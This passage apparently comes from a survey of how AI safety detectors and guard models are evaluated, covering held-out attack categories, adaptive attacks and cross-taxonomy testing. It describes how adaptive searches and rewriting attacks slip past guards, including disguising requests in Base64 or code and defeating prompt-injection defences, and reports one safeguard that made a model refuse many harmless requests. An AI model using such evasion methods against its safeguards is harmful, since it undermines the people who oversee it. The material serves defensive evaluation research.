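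Checkervarty also trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on all the others. This is close to holding out a whole category of attack, except that holding out a category usually means training on all the others. The figures are median AUCs.

| Task | Generated conversations | Real conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 | 11 points |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 | 11 points |
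| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 | 21 points |

The training and test conversations both come from the same generated set in the first column and from existing datasets in the second. The generated categories were apparently more alike, perhaps because a language model writes about different situations in a similar style. A developer who holds out a category but has the same model write all the data could therefore overestimate how well a detector handles unfamiliar categories. The differences between the columns give only a rough estimate of that error, because the columns also differ in the amount and quality of training data.

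Checkervarty recommends this transfer test to developers who have not yet seen real traffic, for deciding how many examples of each kind to generate. The test suits that purpose because the three tasks ranked in the same order on generated and real conversations. But the generated figures would have been far too high as forecasts of real performance, especially for instruction following, where the real AUC of 0.59 is only slightly better than guessing.

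## New attack families and attackers who adapt

Fomin tested a detector on whole categories of attack that were missing from its training data, but the attacks were fixed texts. Real attackers can see what gets blocked and try something else, so a detector that copes with an unfamiliar type of attack may still fail against them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, therefore recommends testing defences on both held-out and adaptive attacks.

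### One guard and four versions of each request

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on attacks unlike its training data. They took 100 unsafe requests in plain language and disguised each in three ways: in a template of innocent-looking instructions, in program code, and in Base64. The guard flagged 72 of the plain requests, 50 in the template, 20 in code and 12 in Base64.

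The requests were the same each time, so differences in subject or in the definition of harm can't explain the drops of 22 to 60 points. These drops are close to r1 − r2 in the formula for inflation. If 60% of real attacks were plain requests, the inflation would be 9 points with the template as the unfamiliar type and 24 with Base64. The guard caught only 72% of these requests in plain form, so the paper's summary exaggerates the effect by comparing the 12% with a published accuracy of up to 95%.

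The test involved only the guard, so it doesn't show how many of the missed requests would have worked. A Base64 request does no harm if the model behind the guard can't decode it.

Performance does not always drop sharply on unfamiliar attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that rescales selected components of the protected model. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its only attack examples in training were plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when training also included two kinds of jailbreak. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four attack families out of a detector's training in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family on average, with no false alarms.

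### Why a fixed test says little about an adaptive attacker

A fixed test measures a detector's recall on a given set of attacks. An adaptive attacker needs only one attack that gets through, and can look for it where the detector is weakest. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because one working attack is enough to show that the defence fails.

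An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting such pictures. One method flagged 98.5% of new adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, and the pictures needed only about 10% more alteration.

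Carlini and Wagner used the same attack algorithm both times and changed only its target, from the original classifier to the defended one. The detector had trained on the algorithm's output, so an unfamiliar type of attack can't explain the collapse.

### Seven safeguards and two adaptive attacks

A defence can also stop one kind of adaptive attack and not another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two kinds against seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak. Both attacks looked for prompts that the safeguard would let through and the model would obey. One was a genetic search, which combined sentences from a fixed pool of 30 and kept varying the most promising combinations. In the other, a language model used the target's replies to rewrite its own prompts. Each attack made three attempts at each of 100 harmful requests.

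| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Instruction that primes the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model that checks prompts and replies | 3% | 19% |

The table leaves out two safeguards that made almost no difference under either attack. The guard was by far the best safeguard against the genetic search, but it hardly helped against the rewriting attack. The best safeguard there was the priming instruction, which had been useless against the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the rewriting attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The difference is 9 attempts in 300, which could easily be chance. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because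 the genetic attacks on each safeguard began with prompts from the undefended run and so got extra search. The rewriting attacks may have had the same advantage.

The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, while the rewriting attack tried 24. Trying fewer prompts could explain why the rewriting attack did worse against the undefended model and six of the safeguards, but not why it did six times better against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found from the prompts that this was because the guard flagged the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, while the rewriting model changed the request until the guard classed it as harmless.

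An attack with a thirtieth of the budget exposed the guard's weakness, so the evidence for that weakness is good. The priming instruction's strength is poorly supported, because the rewriting attack might have beaten it too with 720 candidates. The instruction also made the model refuse 39% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, up from 8%.

A tester who ran only the genetic search would have underestimated the rewriting attack's success rate against the guard by 16 points. This gap looks like the effect of a shared source, if the guard learned from jailbreaks that resemble the sentences in the pool. But the study doesn't trace those jailbreaks and the pool to a common origin, and the two attacks differ in method as well as wording, so the gap can't be read as inflation from a shared taxonomy.

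A search that is too weak can make a detector look more protective than it is, as results for the middle-layer probe show. On Vicuna, the probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests but none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, it blocked 48 of 100 prompts from the same kind of search. In all 48 cases, the search had run out of budget before finding a prompt that could pass the probe. Only one of those 48 requests had worked against Llama 2 with no safeguard, so the probe added almost no protection despite its 48% block rate.

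### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers working on image classifiers had met this problem before. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven disrupted the signal that standard attack algorithms follow, which stopped those algorithms without making the classifiers much more robust. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

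Developers responded by testing more thoroughly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and defeated every one using known tools. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Carlini and Wagner had warned in 2017 that the most obvious way of adapting an attack often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

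The choice of search method matters for language models too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of Spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Adapting the attack to Spotlighting raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 82% with one search method, but only from 75% to 82% with another. A tester who had used only the first method, without adapting it, would have thought the defence was strong.

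Increasing the attacker's budget is a useful check. *AttriGuard* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, raised the budget from 200 to 500 attempts per case. The attacks then succeeded more often against earlier defences but not against AttriGuard. This suggests that 200 attempts were enough for that search against AttriGuard, although a different kind of search might do better, as the rewriting attack did against the guard.

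A stronger attack doesn't fix every fault in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same and changed only the text the defence could read during scoring. Depending on that text, the defence's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the lesson from image classifiers to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three use special prompts, three train the model on attacks, four are detectors and two rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but when Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, most rates were above 90%. The lowest was 71%, against PIGuard, the detector that Liu found had been trained on one of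 its benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results.

The gap of 70 to 90 points between the original and adaptive tests can't be attributed entirely to defences and attacks coming from the same source, because the tests also differed in how many attempts the attacker had. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, the fixed test used a single attack template, while the adaptive search had up to 800 attempts per scenario and needed only one success.

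| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Gap | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 70 points | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 71 points | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 74 points | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 75 points | 39% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 71 points | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 68 points | 72% |
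| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 62 points | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 89 points | 58% |

The adaptive search did far better than the fixed template, with or without a defence. The gap between them is 70 points even with no defence, when there is no detector to share a taxonomy with the attacks. Most of the other gaps are about the same size, and only MELON's is clearly larger.

The defences did appear to help less against adaptive attacks, however. PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 30% to zero, but that of the adaptive attack only from 100% to 71%. Its training on known attacks may have helped it recognise the fixed template. But the adaptive search also received PIGuard's scores as feedback and could make hundreds of attempts. To isolate the effect of a shared source, a tester would need attacks from an independent author who had no access to PIGuard, with one attempt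 per scenario.

The size of the gap also depends on the attack and the model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers seven of the same defences. On one model, the best attack's average success rate across the defences was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was only 11.5 points.

### Worst-case attackers and ordinary ones

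Most people who attack a chatbot don't have an optimised search and 800 attempts, so a worst-case test may overstate everyday risk. Nasr and colleagues' own results partly support this objection. They also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Every scenario had at least one successful attack, but with MELON in place, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

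The success rate per submission is a poor way to judge a defence, though, because participants differ in skill and effort. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it, but the detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring how much computation an attack needs. Within ten attempts, a template-based attack that needs little computation succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models and 94% of requests to the largest. Reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, a difference that the ten-attempt success rates barely show. An operator could use such figures to judge whether an attacker would find an attack worth the effort.

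The relevant measure is how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. One version of the Tulu 3 model held two high-effort attacks below a 50% success rate, but the low-effort templates still reached 50%. Someone who copies a published jailbreak also avoids almost all the effort of finding it.

The average figure for ordinary attackers is a reasonable guide when each success does little damage, as with spam. If one success could be disastrous, the operator needs to know what the most capable attacker can do.

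Newer models resist both fixed and adaptive attacks better, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts, in campaigns of 50,000. Adaptive search succeeded in 2.7% to 8.2%, depending on the model version. The best version did better partly because it refused more requests.

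### What no successful attack shows

A test may also end without a single success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a tester can conclude from this. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that 520 independent attacks all fail is

(1 − p)^520.

If the true success rate were 0.57%, the chance of seeing no successes on AdvBench's 520 prompts would be 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1 in 174. That is useful for ruling out common failures but not rare ones. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing no successes.

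The calculation assumes independent prompts, but prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.1%.

The upper limit on the success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking test attacks to real ones, a test in which no attack succeeds puts no upper limit on the real success rate. That assumption is hard to defend if the test and the detector share a taxonomy.

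An adaptive attack campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last. By the formula above, one failed campaign shows only that such campaigns succeed less than 95% of the time, and five failures lower that limit to 45%.

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Let q1 be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

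(1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

If q1 is 90% and q0 is 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed test for distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 prompts to cut the odds as much. If q0 is 85% instead, the odds fall only to two thirds of their previous value, because the campaign succeeds against almost everything. A weak campaign, with q1 at 20% and q0 at 10%, lowers the odds by just 11%.

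Testers can estimate q1 by running the same attack on a system they know to be vulnerable. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the rewriting attack succeeded in only 22% of attempts on Vicuna with no safeguard, so its failures against the priming instruction are weak evidence that the instruction works. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence. If it had failed against one of the defences, that would have been much better evidence of protection.

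## Testing a detector against a different taxonomy

Kaur's argument implies that a tester needs some reason to think the test attacks resemble real ones. Collecting attacks under someone else's taxonomy isn't enough to establish that, but it does show how a detector handles attacks its builders did not define. Fomin's category hold-out is close to this kind of test, except that one person had sorted all the datasets into categories. A stricter test trains one detector on each of several taxonomies by different authors, then tests every detector on all of them. The results form a cross-taxonomy matrix, whose diagonal contains the scores developers usually publish, from detectors tested on the taxonomy they were trained on.

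### Building the matrix

1. Trace the sources. For each taxonomy, record who wrote the definitions, where the texts came from, which model generated or rewrote them, and who labelled them.
2. Remove duplicates across all the collections, including near-copies and texts that differ only in their wrapper.
3. Train one detector on each taxonomy, starting from the same base model, with the same number of examples and the same proportion of attacks.
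4. Test every detector on fresh items from every taxonomy, all in the same format. On the diagonal, the test holds out items or groups of related items. Everywhere else, it holds out a whole taxonomy.
5. Set each detector's threshold on a common pool of harmless texts that every taxonomy permits, so that all the detectors have the same false-positive rate.

Unless detectors are compared at the same false-positive rate, one that flags more of everything would seem to cope better with unfamiliar attacks. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) fixed this rate at 0.1%. Their detector caught 65.3% of injections, and an earlier detector, PromptGuard, caught 9.4%. They measured both on the evaluation split of a benchmark whose training split they had used for their own detector, so only their detector was tested on the taxonomy it was trained on. The 56-point gap therefore combines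 a better detector with the advantage of training on the same benchmark, in unknown proportions. Measuring such a low false-positive rate also requires a large pool of harmless texts.

The pool has to be harmless under every policy. In PromptShield, a chat message without an injection counts as harmless even if it breaks the provider's other rules. A detector that also targets jailbreaks might correctly flag such a message under its own policy. The tester would then raise the detector's threshold to get back to a 0.1% false positive rate, and its recall on injections would fall. Jacob and colleagues filtered toxic messages out of one of their chat collections, which should limit this effect.

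### A worked example

Suppose three teams wrote taxonomies A, B and C, and a tester followed the five steps at a false-positive rate of 1%. These recall figures are invented.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 94% | 71% | 66% |
| Trained on B | 68% | 92% | 74% |
| Trained on C | 63% | 70% | 95% |

Each column uses one set of attacks, so comparisons within a column are fair. On A's attacks, the home detector catches 94% and the other two average 65.5%, a gap of 28.5 points. The gap is 21.5 points on B's attacks and 25 on C's, so the mean gap is 25 points.

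Comparisons along a row also depend on how hard each test is. The detector trained on A does worse on C's attacks than on B's, but that may be because C's attacks are harder to detect. In a complete table, the row gaps also average 25 points, because they use the same nine numbers. The distinction matters more when a developer tests only one detector, as most do, and so has only one row.

The 25 points estimate r1 − r2 in the inflation formula, the difference between recall inside and outside the taxonomy. If each taxonomy covered 60% of real attacks, the inflation would be 10 points. The estimate is too low if the taxonomies overlap. For example, if half of B's attacks also fit A's categories and A's detector catches 94% of those, it must catch only 48% of the other half to reach 71% overall. The gap between attacks inside and outside A's taxonomy would then be 46 points instead of 23.

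### When the detector's policy permits the item

A low score on a different taxonomy doesn't always mean that the detector failed. If taxonomy B forbids gambling advice and taxonomy A allows it, a detector trained on A correctly follows its own policy when it allows a gambling question. A similar mismatch occurred when Maiorano's jailbreak rules were applied to AdvBench's plain requests, and when a scorer without a misinformation category judged fake news.

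In the invented table, off-diagonal recall averages 68.7%, so the detectors miss 31.3 of every 100 attacks. Suppose reviewers find that 40% of those misses, or 12.5 items, are allowed by the policy of the detector that missed them. Removing those items raises recall to 68.7 out of 87.5, or 78.5%. Average recall on the diagonal is still 93.7%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to about 15. Roughly ten points of the original gap came from policy differences, and the rest came from failures to detect.

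For any recall R and any share s of misses that the policy permits, the adjusted recall is

R / (1 − s × (1 − R)).

In this example, the gap would disappear only if s reached about 85%. A developer who attributes the whole gap to policy is therefore making a strong claim about the misses, which reviewers can check.

The reviewers need to relabel every item, not only the misses. The detector will also have flagged some items that its own policy permits, perhaps because they look like forbidden ones, and those are false alarms. If there were 5 of these among the 68.7 detections, the adjusted recall would be 77.2% instead of 78.5%. The detector's policy may also forbid some items that are harmless under the other taxonomy, and flagging those would be correct.

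The procedure has to stop the developer from explaining away misses, so the developer finalizes the written policy before the test. Reviewers label the items in random order, without seeing the original labels or the detector's decisions. If the policy is too vague for two reviewers to agree on an item, the tester reports that item separately.

Both figures belong in the results. The 78.5% measures how well the detectors enforce their own policies on unfamiliar material, while the 68.7% measures how well they would protect an operator who wants to block everything the other taxonomies forbid. A bank that buys a detector and then applies its own rules needs the lower figure.

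Whether an image is labelled unsafe can depend heavily on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 62 unsafe images, each paired with an edited version without the offending detail. Annotators labelled the same images under five policies, from one that permits everything to one that forbids pictures of a kiss. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. A detector that applied the most permissive policy perfectly would miss every image that the strictest one forbids, but none of these would count as misses if the images were relabelled under the detector's own policy. The policies at both ends were deliberately counterintuitive, so companies' real policies probably differ less.

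### Holding out one of five published taxonomies

In *PolicyMem*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on five public datasets of language models' replies, each with its own taxonomy: BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, BingoGuard and SafeRLHF. The detector turns each written policy into a region of a language model's internal space and measures how closely a reply matches each region. For each test, the researchers trained it on four taxonomies, left out the fifth's policies, and tested it on the fifth's replies. The average AUC was 0.958 with all five taxonomies in training and 0.930 with the tested one left out.

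This 2.8-point drop is much smaller than the 8.4-point drop Fomin found when leaving out datasets. One reason may be that each detector had trained on four taxonomies of general harmful content, so few harms would be completely unfamiliar. Another is that BeaverTails and SafeRLHF share several authors, so leaving out one still leaves a closely related taxonomy in training. Bei and colleagues caution that a single threshold may not suit all five taxonomies, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate could have fallen further than AUC did.

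In another experiment, the detector was given the written policies of Aegis 2.0 but no labelled examples from it. Its detection score reached 92% of that of a version trained on all five taxonomies. It was much worse at naming the policy that a reply had violated, scoring 0.27 out of 1. With 50 examples per policy, its score on that task reached 93% of the fully trained version's. Because the detector could recognise harmful replies without identifying the rule they broke, good detection across taxonomies may reflect a general notion of harm that most policies share, and it could fail on a policy with unusual rules.

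### Guards that read a policy at run time

Some newer guard models, which are language models trained as detectors, take the policy as part of their input. *RePolicy* (2026) distinguishes guards with predefined categories, such as WildGuard and Llama Guard, from guards such as DynaGuard and Granite Guardian that judge a text against criteria the user supplies. The guard in *SingGuard* (2026) has a default taxonomy that an operator can narrow, expand or replace. A tester can give guards like these B's policy before testing them on B's attacks. This should remove the policy objection, provided the guard applies the policy it is given.

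In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such a guard on 19 taxonomies with 167 policies. They tested it on four datasets with taxonomies from its training and four with unfamiliar ones. The version built on Qwen3-8B had an average accuracy of 86.4% on familiar taxonomies and 93.1% on unfamiliar ones. The table shows why these averages can't be compared directly, so the gap of almost 7 points can't be taken to mean that sharing a taxonomy lowered the score.

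| Base model | Familiar taxonomies, before and after training | Gain | Unfamiliar taxonomies, before and after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.87% to 86.36% | 2.5 points | 92.70% to 93.11% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.34% to 85.68% | 7.3 points | 86.89% to 92.84% | 6.0 points |

The unfamiliar tests were easier even for the untrained models. Training raised scores over the base model slightly more on familiar taxonomies than on unfamiliar ones, by 2.1 points for one model and 1.4 for the other. That difference may be a ceiling effect, because a model that is already 93% accurate has little room to improve. These results give little sign that familiarity with a taxonomy inflates scores, perhaps because 19 taxonomies already cover most of what an unfamiliar one would contain.

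The same tests show that a guard can fail to apply the policy it receives. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified content as safe or unsafe 79% of the time on the first four datasets and 92% on the other four, but named the right category in only 2% and 6% of cases. Li and colleagues inspected its output and found that it used its own fixed format instead of the supplied categories, a failure that a test recording only safe or unsafe would not have revealed.

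Training on a single policy can have the same effect. Piao and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on one of their five policies at a time, then tested each version on all five, supplying the relevant policy each time. One policy permits everything, and the model trained on it learned to label every image safe. It was 100% accurate under that policy and had an F1 score of zero under the other four.

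Comparing the two strictest policies is more realistic. On the strictest policy, the model scored 84.4 after training on that policy and 58.4 after training on the second strictest, a gap of 26 points. On the second strictest policy, the two versions scored 73.0 and 73.7, a gap of only 0.7 points. The gap can therefore be large in one direction and negligible in the other, which testing only one detector wouldn't reveal.

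The guard's training method also matters. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that accompanies its training data and 43.6 on UnsafeBench, which uses other categories. Piao and colleagues used the same training data but rewarded their model for correct decisions under varying policies, and it scored 71.8 on the first benchmark and 62.4 on UnsafeBench. A buyer who saw only the first benchmark would choose QwenGuard, which led by 13 points there but trailed by 19 on UnsafeBench.

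### Guards tested on their own teams' benchmarks

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares several guards on three benchmarks. ATBench contains records of AI agents using tools over many steps. PolicyGuardBench pairs an agent's record with a policy, and DynaBench pairs a conversation with a policy. Three of the guards came from teams that also built one of the benchmarks. AgentDoG has several authors in common with ATBench, and the PolicyGuard and DynaGuard papers introduced PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench along with their guards. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

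| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 |
| PolicyGuard | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |
| DynaGuard | 60.47 | 59.25 | 75.50 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| UniGuard, trained from Qwen3Guard | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| UniGuard with added policies | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |

The first three rows form a matrix like the invented one, and each guard leads the other two on its own team's benchmark. The home guard beats the average of the other two by 37, 28 and 7 points, a mean of 24. The similarity to the 25 points in the invented example is a coincidence. The three guards differ in base model, training method and input format as well as in taxonomy. PolicyGuard's 7.05 on ATBench accounts for much of the mean. Comparing each home guard with the better of the other two reduces the mean gap to 14 points.

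Format alone can cause a very low score. UniGuard's developers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation, an agent's record and a record of several agents working together. Training on this data raised the score on PolicyGuardBench from 4.26 to 64.78, even though none of it contained a policy to apply, so unfamiliar policies can't fully explain Qwen3Guard's failure there.

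Some of that rise may come from flagging more items. On a benchmark where half the items are violations, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 66.7, so the table's scores of around 60 to 65 are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate.

The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of a shared source best, because the guard stays the same and only its training data changes. Pham and colleagues generated extra examples from PolicyGuardBench's training split and added them to UniGuard's training data. UniGuard's score rose by 5.48 points on PolicyGuardBench, 0.39 on DynaBench and 0.14 on ATBench. The researchers attribute the larger gain to the training policies covering the same domain as the test policies.

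The home advantage from the added policies is therefore about 5.2 points. The smaller gains could easily be noise, since an unrelated change to UniGuard's training moved its PolicyGuardBench score by 2 points. An operator whose policies resemble those in PolicyGuardBench would probably get most of the headline gain of more than 5 points, but the DynaBench results suggest that an operator with other policies would get almost none of it.

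### Whether differently named taxonomies are independent

All these comparisons assume that the taxonomies were developed separately, but their names are poor evidence of that. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier with seven categories, C1 to C7. Its developers grouped the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and extended the scope of two. They did this openly, so that each category could be converted back into AILuminate's codes. Someone who saw only the two lists might mistake an AILuminate test of this classifier for an independent one.

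Datasets can change names too. GSPR's training data includes GuardSet-X, a collection of safety policies and examples. *Poly-Guard* (2025) appears to be the same dataset, since it has the same subtitle and dates from the same month. A tester who chose Poly-Guard as an outside test could therefore be testing GSPR on its own training source.

Attack names are no more reliable. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, had a language model extract attacks from 932 papers on language-model security. The GCG attack alone appeared under 29 names, so two lists of techniques could look different while describing mostly the same attacks.

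To find out how much of the field public benchmarks cover, they sorted 507 types of attack into a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: harmful text, control of tools, stolen information and disruption of the service. Its six columns are techniques:

- direct instructions
- persuasion and deception
- disguised text
- images or audio
- injection through outside content
- manipulation of the model's internals

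HarmBench covers four of the 24 cells, all in the harmful-text row and two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells in the injection column. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six cells, or 25%. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add none. No benchmark in the audit tests disruption of the service, although one published attack makes models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, at the operator's expense.

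Coverage is about 80% when measured by types of attack instead of cells, because most published attacks fall in the cells that HarmBench covers. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower, cell-based figure, arguing that the higher one reflects what researchers have chosen to study and not what matters most. Neither figure is c, the share of real attack attempts inside a taxonomy, and the estimated inflation depends heavily on which one is used in its place. If recall is 95% inside the covered region and 50% outside it, the inflation would be 34 points at 25% coverage and 9 points at 80%.

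The grid is itself a taxonomy with gaps. It has no entry for stealing information through injected content, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for that. Sorting attacks into it takes judgement. When two people classified the same 115 attacks, they chose the same cell for 86% of them. Such disagreements affect the main finding less, because Iyer and colleagues placed the benchmarks by reading their documentation, and a row that no benchmark tests stays empty however finely they divide the columns.

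The best second taxonomy has the same purpose as the detector's own but independently written definitions and attacks. In the audit, HarmBench and JailbreakBench test the same part of the grid, so a detector's results on the two are comparable, but training on one helps prepare the detector for the other. HarmBench and InjecAgent share no cells, but a filter for harmful requests isn't designed to catch a planted instruction to send an email, so most of its misses on InjecAgent would reflect differences in policy.

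A closely related taxonomy is not different enough for this test. *Poly-Guard* reports results for 19 guards in eight domains, including social media and human resources. Guards did well in some domains and badly in others, but their results were consistent within each domain. A guard that does well on online messaging will therefore probably do well on streaming too, so the second test adds little.

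The matrix can reveal a hidden relationship between taxonomies. In the invented table, the detector trained on B catches 74% of C's attacks, while the one trained on A catches 66%, so B may be closer to C than A is. If the tester then found that B and C were derived from the same list, testing B's detector on C and C's detector on B would no longer give independent results. Without those two cells, the three gaps would be 28.5, 21 and 29 points, and the mean gap would rise from 25 to 26.2 points.

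### Sharing a taxonomy on purpose

A shared taxonomy is the right choice when the test checks whether a system follows a stated policy. If a company promises that its chatbot follows a certain standard, the prompts should come from that standard and the scorer should apply its definitions. A scorer using someone else's definition of harm would fail the chatbot for breaking rules the company never promised it would follow.

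AILuminate (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind. It is based on a written assessment standard that defines 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, defamation and specialised advice, and sets out when a chatbot's reply counts as a violation. The prompts cover the 12 categories, and the developers fine-tuned a group of safety models to score the replies. People rate a small share of the replies to check the models' accuracy. A chatbot receives a grade from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard.

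The organisers publish a set of practice prompts and keep the test prompts hidden. The test used over 24,000 prompts at launch, and developers of the tested models had no advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the scorer, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Google DeepMind (2026) describes a cryptographic way to enforce this kind of secrecy. An outside evaluator runs its prompts on a Gemini model without seeing the model's weights, and Google can't see the prompts.

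Hidden prompts protect against memorisation, which is the r0 − r1 term in the formula for inflation. They don't reduce the other term, because they cover the same 12 hazards as the practice prompts. A developer can earn a better grade by studying the standard and training a detector on its categories, which is the intended result for a conformity test.

A good grade is evidence that a chatbot seldom violated the standard when answering single English prompts like those in the test. It is weak evidence about harms outside the 12 categories or harms that develop over a long conversation. The grade is also a relative measure of safety, because MLCommons sets it by comparing the chatbot's violations with those of fairly small, openly available reference models. Ghosh and colleagues write that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

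A good AILuminate grade also does not show that a chatbot can resist a determined attacker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models had grades of Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons has drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark to measure this drop. The draft covers more attack techniques but keeps AILuminate's hazard taxonomy and scorer, so its definition of harm is no broader. The scorer's errors will cancel out of the measured drop only if they are equally common on ordinary and jailbroken replies.

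The scorer can also unintentionally narrow a conformity test. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) explains that automated scorers can't handle some prompts reliably, and that benchmark developers typically either accept noisy scores or quietly drop the prompts. Dropping them makes the attack set depend partly on what the scorer can handle, and tends to remove the hardest cases, where the standard's boundaries most need testing. MLCommons now plans to send such prompts to qualified human reviewers.
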